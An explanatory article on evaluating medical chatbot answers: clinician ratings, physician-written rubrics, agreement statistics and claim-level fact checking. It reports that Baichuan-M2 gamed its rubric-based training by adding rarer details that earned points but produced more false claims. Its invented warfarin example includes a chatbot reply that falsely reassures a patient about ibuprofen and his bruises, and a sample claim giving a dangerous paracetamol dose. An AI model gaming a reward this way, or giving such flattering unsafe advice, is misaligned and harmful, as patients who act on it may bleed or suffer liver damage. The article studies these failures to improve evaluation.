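# Expert ratings and fact checks of medical answers from large language models, and what their correlation shows

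## Two ways to judge a medical answer

Researchers judge the medical answers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, in two main ways. In one, doctors or other clinicians rate an answer's helpfulness or quality. In the other, people or software check the answer's statements against medical evidence. The two results are often positively correlated. Whether this means a highly rated answer is safe to follow depends on what each method measures and what both leave out.

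Many people get medical answers from large language models. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, says more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, and Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* gives 230 million for January. Both figures are OpenAI's own counts and cover questions ranging from puzzling lab results to plans for healthier habits. KFF, an American health policy organisation, surveyed 2,480 US adults in May 2026 and found that 29% used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024, according to WHIO's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*. In Britain, almost three in ten people get health advice from chatbots, according to The Week's *How AI could change your trip to the doctors*.

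Nearly all people who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, according to a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey reported in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026). Few patients are well placed to judge whether the information is correct, although 56% of the regular users in the KFF poll felt confident that they could tell true from false.

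### Why an answer key is not enough

The oldest way to test a language model's medical knowledge is to give it a multiple-choice exam. *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (Wang, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), a survey of evaluation methods, cites two early milestones: Google's Med-PaLM scored 67.6% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and its successor, Med-PaLM 2, scored 86.5%. Both systems are now outdated, but the exam format is still used because it is easy to mark. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares twelve models on 3,076 multiple-choice questions. A program extracts the option each model picks and compares it with the answer key, and accuracy is the fraction of picks that match.

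Answers are harder to mark without multiple-choice options. In the second setting of *From Small to Large*, the model sees only the question and writes its own answer. An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers, then decides whether the free text means the same as the answer in the key. This is still relatively easy, because each question was written to have one right answer.

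*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) explains that judging responses is difficult because two can differ in wording, detail, order and terminology and both be clinically correct, while a single response can mix correct and incorrect information. Counting the words that a response shares with a reference answer does not help much, because "ibuprofen is safe with warfarin" and "ibuprofen is not safe with warfarin" have opposite meanings but differ by one word.

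The form of the question may also affect how well chatbots do. *AI chatbots give misleading medical advice 50% of the time, study finds*, in The Spokesman-Review, describes a BMJ Open study of ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek. The researchers judged about half of the responses problematic and almost a fifth highly problematic, and the chatbots did worse on open-ended prompts than on closed ones. An exam score is therefore a poor guide to how often a patient's own question will get a sound reply, so someone has to read and evaluate the replies.

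### Helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety

A helpfulness rating is a person's score for how useful an answer is to whoever asked the question. The rater need not have checked any of the answer's statements. Even when the scoring sheet includes accuracy, the instructions may let raters decide how much to check. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, for example, compares replies that health workers in Nigeria wrote with and without help from GPT. The evaluators had no specific instructions to look for hallucinations (plausible statements with no basis in fact), and they were to weigh any errors they noticed when scoring broad categories such as accuracy and safety.

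Factual accuracy is how closely an answer's statements agree with current medical evidence or guidelines. To measure it, a checker usually splits the answer into claims that can be judged separately. Factual precision is the share of those claims that the evidence supports. A fact check is independent if the people or software doing it did not give the helpfulness rating and cannot see it.

Safety means a low probability of harm, weighted by severity, when people act on the answers. It depends more on how people use the answers than on the text itself. A false statement about blood thinners won't harm a reader who takes none, and most people who do take them and follow it once would probably be fine, so safety is hard to judge from a single case. Harm is weighted by severity because a bleed in the brain has to count for more than a bruise, even if bruises are far more common.

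The idea that these are separate properties predates the current wave of medical chatbots. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, proposes that a general assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and warns that the best behaviour would involve a compromise between them. It includes accurate information under honesty, which it describes as the most objective of the three. Its notes on harmlessness deal mostly with offensive content and requests for help in dangerous acts. In medicine, the usual worry is instead that a patient will ask a sensible question in good faith and get an answer that hurts him.

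Evaluators of medical answers nominally treat accuracy as separate from other qualities. OpenAI's physician-written scoring guides assess accuracy, safety, communication and completeness, among other qualities. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 42 questions about diabetic kidney disease to ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. Clinical raters, who did not know which chatbot had written each of the 252 responses, scored each one separately for safety, accuracy and empathy. But the same five people gave all three scores, so even a careful accuracy score is not an independent fact check.

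### An example: ibuprofen and warfarin

An invented case shows that the three properties don't always occur together. A man takes warfarin, a blood thinner (anticoagulant), because he once had a clot in his leg. His back hurts, so he asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen with the warfarin. He adds that he has already been taking ibuprofen since the weekend and has a few bruises he can't explain.

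The medical evidence against taking ibuprofen with blood thinners is fairly clear. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) tells people on warfarin not to take ibuprofen or aspirin unless a doctor has agreed to it (*Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*), and gives the same advice for apixaban, a newer blood thinner (*Cautions with other medicines*). This is because warfarin slows clotting, while ibuprofen interferes with platelets, the blood cells that plug a wound, and can also irritate the stomach lining until it bleeds (Patient.info, *Can I take Warfarin and Ibuprofen together?*).

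The NHS last reviewed its warfarin page in April 2022 and set the next review for April 2025, so a careful checker would also want a newer source. The European Society of Cardiology's *Risk of internal bleeding doubles when people on anticoagulants take NSAID painkillers* summarises one candidate, a Danish study of 51,794 people who took anticoagulants after a clot. Patients who also took an NSAID, an anti-inflammatory painkiller such as ibuprofen, had 2.09 times the bleeding risk of those who took only the anticoagulant. The ratio was 1.79 for ibuprofen specifically, and 3.22 for bleeds in the brain across all NSAIDs. These ratios don't show how common bleeding was among patients who took only the anticoagulant.

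Now suppose that three chatbots reply.

The evasive answer reads, "Warfarin interacts with many medicines. People who take it should check with a doctor or pharmacist before they start a new one. Either of them can advise you about ibuprofen."

The reassuring but unsafe answer reads, "I'm sorry your back is giving you trouble! Ibuprofen is fine with warfarin for a few days. Take it with food, which prevents any bleeding. A few bruises are nothing to worry about. Gentle movement will help your back too."

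The incomplete answer is "It's best to stop the ibuprofen. Taking it with warfarin raises your risk of bleeding, because ibuprofen affects your platelets and can irritate your stomach. Paracetamol is usually a safer painkiller for people on warfarin."

The ratings in this table are guesses at what a clinician would give on a scale from 1 to 5. The middle column shows the number of claims.

| Answer | Clinician's rating | Claims the evidence supports | If the man follows it |
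|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 2 | 3 of 3 | He rings a pharmacist, in his own time |
| Reassuring | 1 | 1 of 4 | He carries on with both drugs |
| Incomplete | 5 | 4 of 4 | He stops the ibuprofen and ignores the bruises |

The evasive answer is accurate but almost useless, because the man asked about one drug and was only told to ask somebody else. It would pass a fact check even though a rater would find little in it to praise.

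The rating of the reassuring answer depends largely on who the rater is. A layperson might well give it a 5, since it is kind, direct and practical. Most clinicians would give it a 1, because this drug interaction is standard textbook material. They would be checking the facts from memory, and here they would reach the same result as the checker. This is one reason to expect clinicians' ratings and fact checks to correlate. But clinicians can catch only the errors they recognise, and they might have missed an interaction between a rarer pair of drugs.

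The incomplete answer is the troubling one. Every sentence in it is true, and it addresses the question and offers an alternative, but it doesn't mention the bruises. The NHS lists unexplained bruising among the possible symptoms of serious bleeding on warfarin, and tells patients with symptoms of bleeding to call its urgent advice line. A smaller omission is the limit on paracetamol. According to the NHS, taking more than four 500 mg tablets a day for longer than a few days may slow clotting in someone on warfarin, but the instructions on an ordinary British packet allow eight a day. A man with a bad back who takes paracetamol as the answer suggests and follows the packet could exceed the limit for people on warfarin.

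A rater who rereads the question carefully might notice that the answer ignores the bruises and lower its score, but the task doesn't require him to reread it. The fact checker is less likely to catch the omission, because he checks only the sentences in the answer, and none of them mentions bruises. The evasive answer, which nobody liked, may be safer because it at least sends the man to a pharmacist, who will probably ask about bleeding.

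### What an answer leaves out

An incomplete answer has an omission, which is something it should have said but did not, such as a warning sign that needs urgent care. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* makes the same point about breathing problems, where a model can give correct background information but still offer unsafe advice because it misses a red flag.

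Omissions are a common kind of error. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark devoted to them, cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues that tested 31 language models on 100 real specialist consultation cases and classed 76.6% of all clinical errors as omissions. The share may be different for questions that patients type into a chatbot.

LLM judges also have trouble detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested them on clinical notes. The best judge flagged 51.3% of the texts in which physicians had marked a wrong statement, and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones. It flagged 8.3% of the notes with something missing, with a false-alarm rate of 6.5%. The size of the gap is approximate because the two sets of notes came from different sources and the false-alarm rates are not quite equal, but these differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

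### What a correlation measures

If we plot a hundred answers as dots on a chart, with helpfulness rating along the bottom and factual precision up the side, a correlation coefficient describes their trend with a number from -1 to 1. It is near 1 if answers with higher ratings tend to have higher precision, near -1 if they tend to have lower precision, and near 0 if the dots show no upward or downward trend.

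Two correlation coefficients are in common use. Pearson's (*r*) uses the scores themselves and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's (ρ) first replaces the scores with ranks (best, second best and so on) and measures how well the two orderings match. If five answers have ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and precisions of 50%, 90%, 92%, 94% and 96%, the order is the same on both measures, so Spearman's coefficient is exactly 1. Pearson's is about 0.78, because precision jumps 40 points between the first two answers and then rises only 2 points at each step, which is not a straight line. Ranks are often the better choice for ratings, since nobody knows whether the step from 2 to 3 on a clinician's scale is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

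Pearson's coefficient can also be higher than Spearman's. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about hospital discharge summaries, compares 23 models' scores on multiple-choice questions with their scores on free-text answers, which GPT-5.4 judged. For questions about the content of the summaries, Pearson's coefficient was 0.948 and Spearman's was 0.879. This can happen when a few models score far above or below the rest, which raises Pearson's coefficient, while models with nearly equal scores change rank between the two formats, which lowers Spearman's.

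Each data point in that comparison represents one model, but the unit of analysis could also be a question or a single answer. The correlation of 0.948 means that models that do well in one format tend to do well in the other. It does not show whether a particular free-text answer is right. It is also consistent with the BMJ Open finding that chatbots do worse on open-ended prompts, because subtracting 20 points from every model's free-text score would not change the coefficient.

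Suppose a study reports a correlation of 0.8 between clinicians' ratings and an independent fact check across individual answers. Neither measures what happened to people who followed the advice. The incomplete answer about ibuprofen would get full marks on both and raise the correlation. What, if anything, can we conclude about safety from such a correlation?

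## How clinicians rate answers

Researchers choose who rates the answers, what the raters see and what kind of score they give. Different choices can produce different scores for the same answers, so how much we can conclude from a correlation between ratings and fact checks depends partly on these choices.

In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, Kremer, Knitza and colleagues (2026) followed a fairly typical procedure. They asked German patient organisations for the 20 most important questions about each of four diseases, including lupus and Sjögren disease. Between 20 August and 7 October 2025, one person put all 80 questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.0 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google Search, starting a new session each time. Five rheumatologists read the answers without knowing which system had produced which. For each question,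 they ranked the four systems from best to worst and scored each answer from 1 to 5 for medical correctness, empathy and comprehensibility. Five patients with each disease did the same, but scored trustworthiness instead of correctness. None of the raters had been trained in how to rate.

### Who rates, and what they know

Five doctors is a normal size for a panel. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies, published up to July 2025, in which people rated health answers from language models. Of these, 22 had one or two raters, 25 had three to five, 21 had six or more, and three did not clearly describe the panel. In 51 of the 71, all the raters were clinicians from one specialty. Such raters know their own field well but may miss problems that a colleague in another field would spot. Some studies also asked clinicians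 to score how comprehensible or empathetic an answer was, which patients are arguably better placed to judge.

Researchers usually hide whether a person or a chatbot wrote each answer, because raters may mark an answer down if they know it came from a chatbot, but the source can be hard to hide. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with the physicians at a German hospital's drug information centre, who answer other doctors' questions about medicines. The study used 70 real queries from June to October 2023 and the free ChatGPT 3.5 of May to September 2023, which is now out of date. The researchers deleted giveaway sentences such as "I am an artificial intelligence" and shuffled each pair of answers, but the three evaluators still recognised ChatGPT's answer in 69, 70 and 70 of the 70 cases. Length alone may have given it away, since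 ChatGPT's answers had a median of 186 words and the physicians' had 77. The evaluators were also co-authors of the paper, so they had some idea of what the results might be.

Blinding mattered less in the rheumatology study. All four answers came from software, so the raters had no colleague to side with.

Neither study's published procedure includes a step for raters to look anything up. They were free to do so, but it might not have helped much. For the three diseases with current European rheumatology guidelines, Kremer and colleagues checked whether the guidelines answered the patients' questions. They found a full answer for 15 of the 60 questions and no answer for 29. A rheumatologist checking an answer about family planning with lupus, for example, would have had to search further or rely on experience.

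### One score or several

Many studies record ratings on a Likert scale, a short series of ordered options, most commonly five, such as "very poor", "poor", "acceptable", "good" and "very good". The best rating can be either the lowest or the highest number. It was 1 in the rheumatology study and 5 in the drug information study. If the answers that the rheumatologists rated best were also the most accurate, their raw scores would correlate negatively with factual precision, and a researcher would have to reverse the scale before comparing the result with studies where higher scores are better.

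The simplest method is a single overall score. Krichevsky and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 5 for "quality of information", meant to cover scientific validity, completeness, usefulness, brevity and openness about uncertainty, among other things. All three evaluators gave the physicians' answers a median of 5 and ChatGPT's a median of 2. A single score is quick to give and was enough to separate two sources that differed this much, but it doesn't show what was wrong with an answer. An answer that scores 3 might be correct but leave out the dose, or be complete but contain a false statement.

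Separate scales are meant to solve this problem. Google's evaluation of Med-PaLM, first released in 2022, is an early example. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) report in *CQA-EVAL* that it used twelve criteria, or "axes", with three-level scales for correctness and harm, and had one rater per answer. They criticise it and similar schemes for giving raters broad categories without detailed guidance on how to use them.

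In Ayers and colleagues (2023), three evaluators compared physicians' replies to patients on a social media forum with replies from an early version of ChatGPT, and scored them for quality and empathy. ChatGPT scored higher on both. Its replies were also about four times as long, with a median of 211 words against 52. Krichevsky and colleagues point out that the evaluators did not assess factual accuracy. The evaluators may well have considered accuracy when they scored quality, but we can't tell how much weight they gave it.

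A scale's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Yang and colleagues found studies that used "usefulness" to mean relevance, completeness or clarity, and five of the 71 studies didn't define their scales. Accuracy was the most commonly rated quality. Only 12 studies had raters judge whether an answer could cause harm, and only one had them judge whether it gave suitable warnings. So in most of these studies, raters had no specific item for recording that the answer about ibuprofen and warfarin ignored the man's bruises.

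### Rubrics written by physicians

A rubric is a list of things that a good answer should do, with points for each. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation (National Law Review, *HealthBench*). The benchmark covers seven themes, such as emergency referrals and asking for missing context. *TheraAgent*, a paper on treatment planning that uses part of HealthBench, says that 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed to the benchmark. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum it could have earned (*TheraAgent*, 2026).

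Here is an invented rubric for answers to the man who takes ibuprofen with warfarin, applied to the incomplete answer that told him to stop the ibuprofen but didn't mention his bruises.

| Criterion | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the bruises may be a sign of bleeding and need urgent advice | 10 | 0 |
| Tells him to stop the ibuprofen | 5 | 5 |
| Gives the paracetamol limit for people on warfarin | 3 | 0 |
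| Explains why the two drugs are risky together | 2 | 2 |

The answer earns 7 points out of 20, or 35%, although a clinician reading it quickly might have given it 5 out of 5. The great advantage of a rubric is that the physician has to work out and write down what the man needs to hear, so an answer that omits it loses points even if it reads well. But an answer loses no points for an omission the physician didn't think of or a false statement that no criterion covers.

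The total score also doesn't show what the points were for. An answer that did everything except mention the bruises would score 50%, the same as one that only told him to get urgent advice about them. Most doctors would much rather he read the second answer.

Physicians write the criteria, but an LLM judge usually does the marking, because paying doctors to apply thousands of criteria to every new model would be expensive. A HealthBench score is a rating by clinicians only in a limited sense, since in most cases no clinician has read the answer.

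An average over thousands of conversations can also hide poor answers on rare topics. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), an outside critique in *BMJ Mental Health*, identifies 332 mental health conversations in HealthBench. Of these, 26.8% concern postpartum depression, 4.5% suicidal crisis (about 15 conversations) and 0.9% psychosis (about three). A model could handle all three psychosis conversations badly with almost no effect on its overall score. The critique recommends reporting separate results for each domain and each kind of failure.

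OpenAI followed HealthBench with a harder version for doctors' own questions, *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026). Its 525 cases, chosen from 15,079 candidates, are conversations between physicians and ChatGPT for Clinicians about patient care, paperwork and medical research. In about a third of them, the physicians were trying to make the model fail. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases, and GPT-5.4 marks the answers. The researchers also asked physicians to write their own answers to cases in their specialties, with unlimited time and access to the web.

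GPT-5.4 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians scored higher than the physicians and every other model in the comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI made the benchmark, the winning product and the model that graded the answers, and that it released the benchmark alongside the product.

This is a conflict of interest, but it's unclear which way it biases the result. Hicks and colleagues chose cases that were difficult for recent OpenAI models, and such cases are about 3.5 times as common in the benchmark as among the candidates. This should put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, since a rival may fail on different cases that were never selected. But a company that knows what its physicians reward can train its product accordingly, and a judge may give higher scores to answers written in a style like its own. An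 outside group could resolve some of this uncertainty by having physicians grade a sample of the answers without knowing their source.

Later results have mostly come from companies too. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI reference tool for doctors, reported that its Darwin model beat Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash on HealthBench Professional in a comparison it ran itself, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. The company cautioned that the benchmark tests models working alone, whereas doctors use these tools to help them decide, so a good answer is one that leads to a better decision.

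In June 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model for free users, scored higher on both benchmarks than the model it replaced. It also had a panel of physicians compare the model's answers with those of other physicians. Over 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated the model's answers higher on criteria including accuracy and completeness. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI had not published any of these results for outside review.

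### Choosing the better answer

Raters may find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to decide whether one deserves a 3 or a 4. In a pairwise preference task, they see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A ranking gives the same kind of information, because a rheumatologist who puts four answers in order has in effect made six pairwise choices.

To turn many such choices into a score for each model, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every chatbot a positive number, its strength. If chatbot A has strength *a* and chatbot B has strength *b*, the probability that a rater prefers A's answer is

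P(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

A computer then finds the strengths that best fit the raters' choices. Suppose A has strength 9, B has 3 and C has 1. Raters should prefer A to B 75% of the time (9 out of 12) and B to C 75% of the time (3 out of 4). The model also predicts that they will prefer A to C 90% of the time (9 out of 10), even if nobody has compared A and C directly. That prediction can fail if raters like A and C for different reasons, because the model assumes that a single number can describe each chatbot.

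Strengths of 90, 30 and 10 would give the same probabilities, so the numbers have no absolute meaning. This is a serious limitation for assessing safety. If all three chatbots told the man to keep taking ibuprofen, raters would still prefer one of the answers, perhaps for its advice on stretching, and the chatbot that wrote it would get the highest strength. On a Likert scale, a rater could give all three a 1.

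The method also has trouble with one-sided contests. Krichevsky and colleagues asked three evaluators which answer was better, and the most experienced one chose the physicians' answer all 70 times. No finite strength fits that result exactly, because *a* / (*a* + *b*) never reaches 1. Together, the evaluators chose the physicians' answers 207 times and ChatGPT's three times, which would make the physicians 69 times as strong as ChatGPT.

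### How far raters agree

If one doctor gives an answer a 2 and another gives it a 5, its score depends on which doctor rated it. Researchers check how often this happens by measuring inter-rater reliability. For numerical scores they commonly use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. The rest comes from strict or lenient raters, differences of opinion and chance.

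For the rheumatologists, the ICC was 0.109 for one rater and 0.379 for the mean of five. By this measure, only about a ninth of the variation in one doctor's scores reflected differences between answers that other doctors would also see. Averaging helps because individual quirks partly cancel out. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the mean of *k* raters is

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

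With *r* = 0.109 and *k* = 5, this comes to 0.38, as reported. By the same formula, reaching 0.8 would take 33 rheumatologists, far more than most studies can recruit. Such noise also tends to weaken the correlation between ratings and fact checks.

Average scores for medical correctness were between 1.23 and 1.98, where 1 is the best possible, so these figures don't mean that the rheumatologists disagreed wildly. When nearly all the answers are good, there are few real differences to detect, and most of the variation comes from small quibbles. The same doctors ranked the systems fairly clearly over 80 questions, putting Gemini 2.5 Pro first 63% of the time and Google Search last 57% of the time. The ratings therefore showed which system the doctors preferred, but one doctor's score for one answer was not very informative.

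The drug information study shows that the same raters can agree on one question and disagree on another. Krichevsky and colleagues measured reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. They treated anything under 0.667 as insufficient.

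| What the evaluators judged | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Which answer was better | 0.943 |
| Quality of information | 0.789 |
| Whether an answer contained false information | 0.486 |
| Quality of language | −0.160 |

The 0.943 comes from how often the evaluators disagreed. Three evaluators make three pairs per query, or 210 pairs over 70 queries. The evaluators chose ChatGPT only three times. If these choices were on different queries, one evaluator disagreed with the other two each time, which makes six disagreements in 210 pairs, or 2.86%. With the answers in random order, evaluators choosing by chance would disagree about half the time, and 1 − 0.0286/0.5 is 0.943.

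The evaluators agreed less about errors. As one might expect, a specialist with 23 years of experience reported false information in the most ChatGPT answers, 39 of 70, but a doctor with one year of experience reported it in 32 and a doctor with four years in only 23. The counts differed partly because the evaluators sometimes counted omissions as false information. They could still agree on which answer was better, because the physicians' answers were much stronger overall and ChatGPT's were easy to recognise. High agreement on a preference therefore doesn't show that the raters found the same errors, or any errors.

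### What makes ratings more consistent

Bologna and colleagues looked at 14 earlier studies with expert raters and found that only four reported how much the raters agreed. Yang and colleagues found that researchers mentioned raters' subjectivity more often than any other limitation. They recommend splitting broad ideas such as "quality" into specific questions, defining each point on the scale with an example answer, and having raters practise before they start.

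Bologna and colleagues tested one such change by asking about single sentences instead of whole answers. They took 100 real patient questions from a health app and collected three answers to each, from physicians, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B (both models are now outdated). Six physicians, hired through a freelance website, rated the 300 answers for correctness, relevance and whether they communicated risks, with three physicians rating each answer. The physicians could consult a codebook of definitions and examples at any time. They rated some answers as a whole, others one sentence at a time, and many in both ways at different points in the study.

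The table gives the agreement between physicians as Randolph's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected if they picked options at random. The sentence ratings have two values because the researchers scored them in two ways.

| What the physicians judged | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
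| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Rating individual sentences made the physicians more consistent about correctness, since a false statement is usually contained in a single sentence, but much less consistent about relevance. A sentence on how paracetamol works may be useful background or padding, and it is hard to tell which without considering the whole reply.

Rating answers sentence by sentence instead of as a whole also changed the ranking. On a scale from 0 to 1, the physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when raters judged them whole, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. Sentence by sentence, the physicians scored 0.99, GPT-4 0.98 and Llama 0.93. The physicians' answers were shorter, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters had confused length with correctness. If they are right, some of the advantage that chatbots have in studies with whole-answer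 ratings may come from writing more. To address a similar problem, HealthBench Professional deducts points from answers longer than 2,000 characters.

Sentence ratings took longer, at about 460 seconds per answer compared with 239. To save time, the researchers suggest rating only three sentences from each answer, which gave results close to those from six. This is reasonable for comparing models across hundreds of answers, but not for checking whether a particular answer is dangerous. If one sentence in eight is false, a random sample of three will miss it more often than not.

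Neither method worked well for rating whether answers communicate risks. Raters have to think of the warnings an answer should have contained, and different doctors think of different ones. Bologna and colleagues suggest trying a checklist of risks so that every rater looks for the same warnings.

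## How the facts are checked separately

The usual way of checking an answer claim by claim became popular with FActScore, a 2023 system for checking computer-written biographies against Wikipedia. A person or a language model splits the answer into claims, looks for evidence on each one, and labels it supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Factual precision is the share of claims labelled supported.

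Suppose a chatbot gives the man who takes warfarin an answer that splits into these eight claims.

| | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin | Supported |
| 2 | Ibuprofen interferes with platelets | Supported |
| 3 | Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach lining | Supported |
| 4 | Paracetamol is usually a safer painkiller for people on warfarin | Supported |
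| 5 | An adult can take sixteen 500 mg tablets of paracetamol a day | Contradicted |
| 6 | Unexplained bruises can be a sign of bleeding in people on warfarin | Supported |
| 7 | People on warfarin who have such bruises should get urgent advice | Supported |
| 8 | Gentle movement often helps a bad back | Supported |

Factual precision is 7/8, or 87.5%. The wrong claim is the dose, which is twice the limit on an ordinary packet and could cause liver failure. Suppose a second chatbot gets the dose right but replaces claim 8 with the false statement that warfarin is named after the chemist who discovered it. (It is named after the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation.) That answer also scores 7/8, so a reader who saw only the scores couldn't tell which answer might kill the man.

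Precision depends on how unverifiable claims are counted. If the checker's sources don't cover back exercises, claim 8 becomes unverifiable. Keeping it in the total lowers the first answer's precision to 6/8, or 75%, although nobody has shown that the claim is false. Leaving it out would give 6/7, or 86%.

A model's explanations can contain more unverifiable claims than contradicted ones. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, split the explanations that models gave for their answers to exam-style medical questions into separate claims. An LLM judge compared each claim with the material supplied for the question, including an explanation written by a human. If that didn't settle a claim, the judge searched 346,691 passages from medical textbooks and reference articles for evidence. For GPT-5.4-mini, an average of 4.2% of claims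 were contradicted and 11.0% were unverifiable. For one copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash working alone, the figures were 5.6% and 14.7%. When three copies worked as a panel with a moderator, contradicted claims fell to 4.9% but unverifiable claims rose to 17.4%, so a single score combining the two would hide the drop in contradicted claims.

### Why medical answers are hard to split

Medical statements often hold only under certain conditions, whereas "Michael Collins was a pilot" means the same thing in or out of a biography. "Don't take ibuprofen" is good advice for a man on warfarin but wrong as a rule for everyone. Medical answers also contain instructions, sympathy and hypothetical cases, which don't look much like textbook sentences.

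*MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how splitting an answer into claims can go wrong. One answer told a patient that if the tests were rare or uncommon, the doctors might recommend a specialist who knew the tests better. Using FActScore's instructions, GPT-4o-mini turned this into several claims, including "The tests are rare", which the answer never said, and "They may recommend that you see a specialist", which leaves out the condition. A checker could label both claims correctly without learning whether the original sentence was true.

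MedScore is a set of instructions meant to prevent mistakes when a model splits a medical answer into separate claims. The prompt describes the common mistakes, gives eight worked examples from medical text and includes the rest of the answer as context. The model is instructed to write each claim as a complete statement that keeps its conditions, and to leave out remarks that no medical source could confirm, such as "I spoke with your doctor".

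The researchers tested MedScore on 300 answers that doctors had written on a Reddit forum and that Llama 3.1 405B had expanded with explanations and sympathy. (The models in this study are now outdated.) Two people then checked by hand the claims that each method produced from three of these answers. They found 28 of MedScore's 39 claims valid, compared with 14 of 75 for FActScore and 9 of 10 for VeriScore, a more selective method. The paper's headline gain of up to three times more valid facts comes from the comparison with VeriScore, and three answers is a very small sample. Across all 300 answers, FActScore produced an average of 28.6 claims per answer, MedScore 13.6 and VeriScore 3.9. VeriScore found no claims in 44 of the answers.

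The table shows the average factual precision of the 300 answers under each splitting method. In the first two columns of scores, a model judged the claims from its own knowledge. In the other two, a model compared them with the doctors' original answers or with passages from a medical library.

| Splitting method | GPT-4o's knowledge | OpenBioLLM's knowledge | Doctors' original answers | Medical passages |
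|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 32% | 84% | 81% | 45% |
| MedScore | 70% | 95% | 93% | 63% |
| VeriScore | 82% | 94% | 94% | 65% |

The scores range from 32% to 95% for the same set of answers, except that each method leaves out any answer in which it found no claims. Most of FActScore's claims were malformed, and GPT-4o rejected many of them, while OpenBioLLM, a model specialised in medicine, accepted nearly every claim. The comparison with the doctors' answers shows only that Llama kept to what the doctors wrote, because a claim that repeated a doctor's mistake would count as supported.

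The scores against medical passages are low mainly because the search often failed to find a relevant passage. One claim was that most surgeons recommend four to eight weeks off physically demanding work after removal of a wrist ganglion, a kind of cyst. The search found studies of the operation that gave no such recommendation, and the checking model answered "False". This check has no label for unverifiable claims, so missing evidence lowers the score as much as contrary evidence does. Huang and colleagues advise against relying on any single score. A precision of 63% means little unless we know how the researchers split the answers, where they looked for evidence and which model did the checking. We can compare two chatbots' scores only if all three were the same.

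### HealthBench-Hallu

A newer check measures false claims in the answers that models give to HealthBench's conversations. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, introduce it alongside a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan. GPT-5 splits each answer into claims, and a search program looks through clinical guidelines and similar sources until it has enough evidence to label each one supported, refuted or uncertain. The weighted hallucination rate is

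*H* = (refuted claims + 0.5 × uncertain claims) / all claims

If the answer about warfarin had one refuted claim and one uncertain claim out of eight, its rate would be 1.5/8, or about 19%. Baichuan-M3's rate was 3.5%.

The team had trained an earlier model, Baichuan-M2, mainly to satisfy rubrics. Once its answers met the common criteria, it began adding rarer clinical details that could earn extra points, which made false statements more likely. For M3, the team added a penalty for claims that failed a fact check and compared the result with a version trained without it. The last column below is calculated from the formula.

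| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted | Uncertain | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 without the penalty | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% | 6.5% |
| M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2-High | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% | 3.8% |

The penalty nearly halved the hallucination rate and lowered the HealthBench score by 1.1 points. That is a good trade-off for a medical product, but a developer who looked only at HealthBench would have released the version without the penalty, which made almost twice as many refuted claims.

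M3's lead over GPT-5.2-High depends on how the formula weights uncertain and refuted claims. M3 has the lower weighted rate because it made fewer uncertain claims, but GPT-5.2-High made slightly fewer refuted ones. M3 also had an advantage because, unlike GPT-5.2-High, it was trained with penalties from a less careful version of the software that the benchmark uses.

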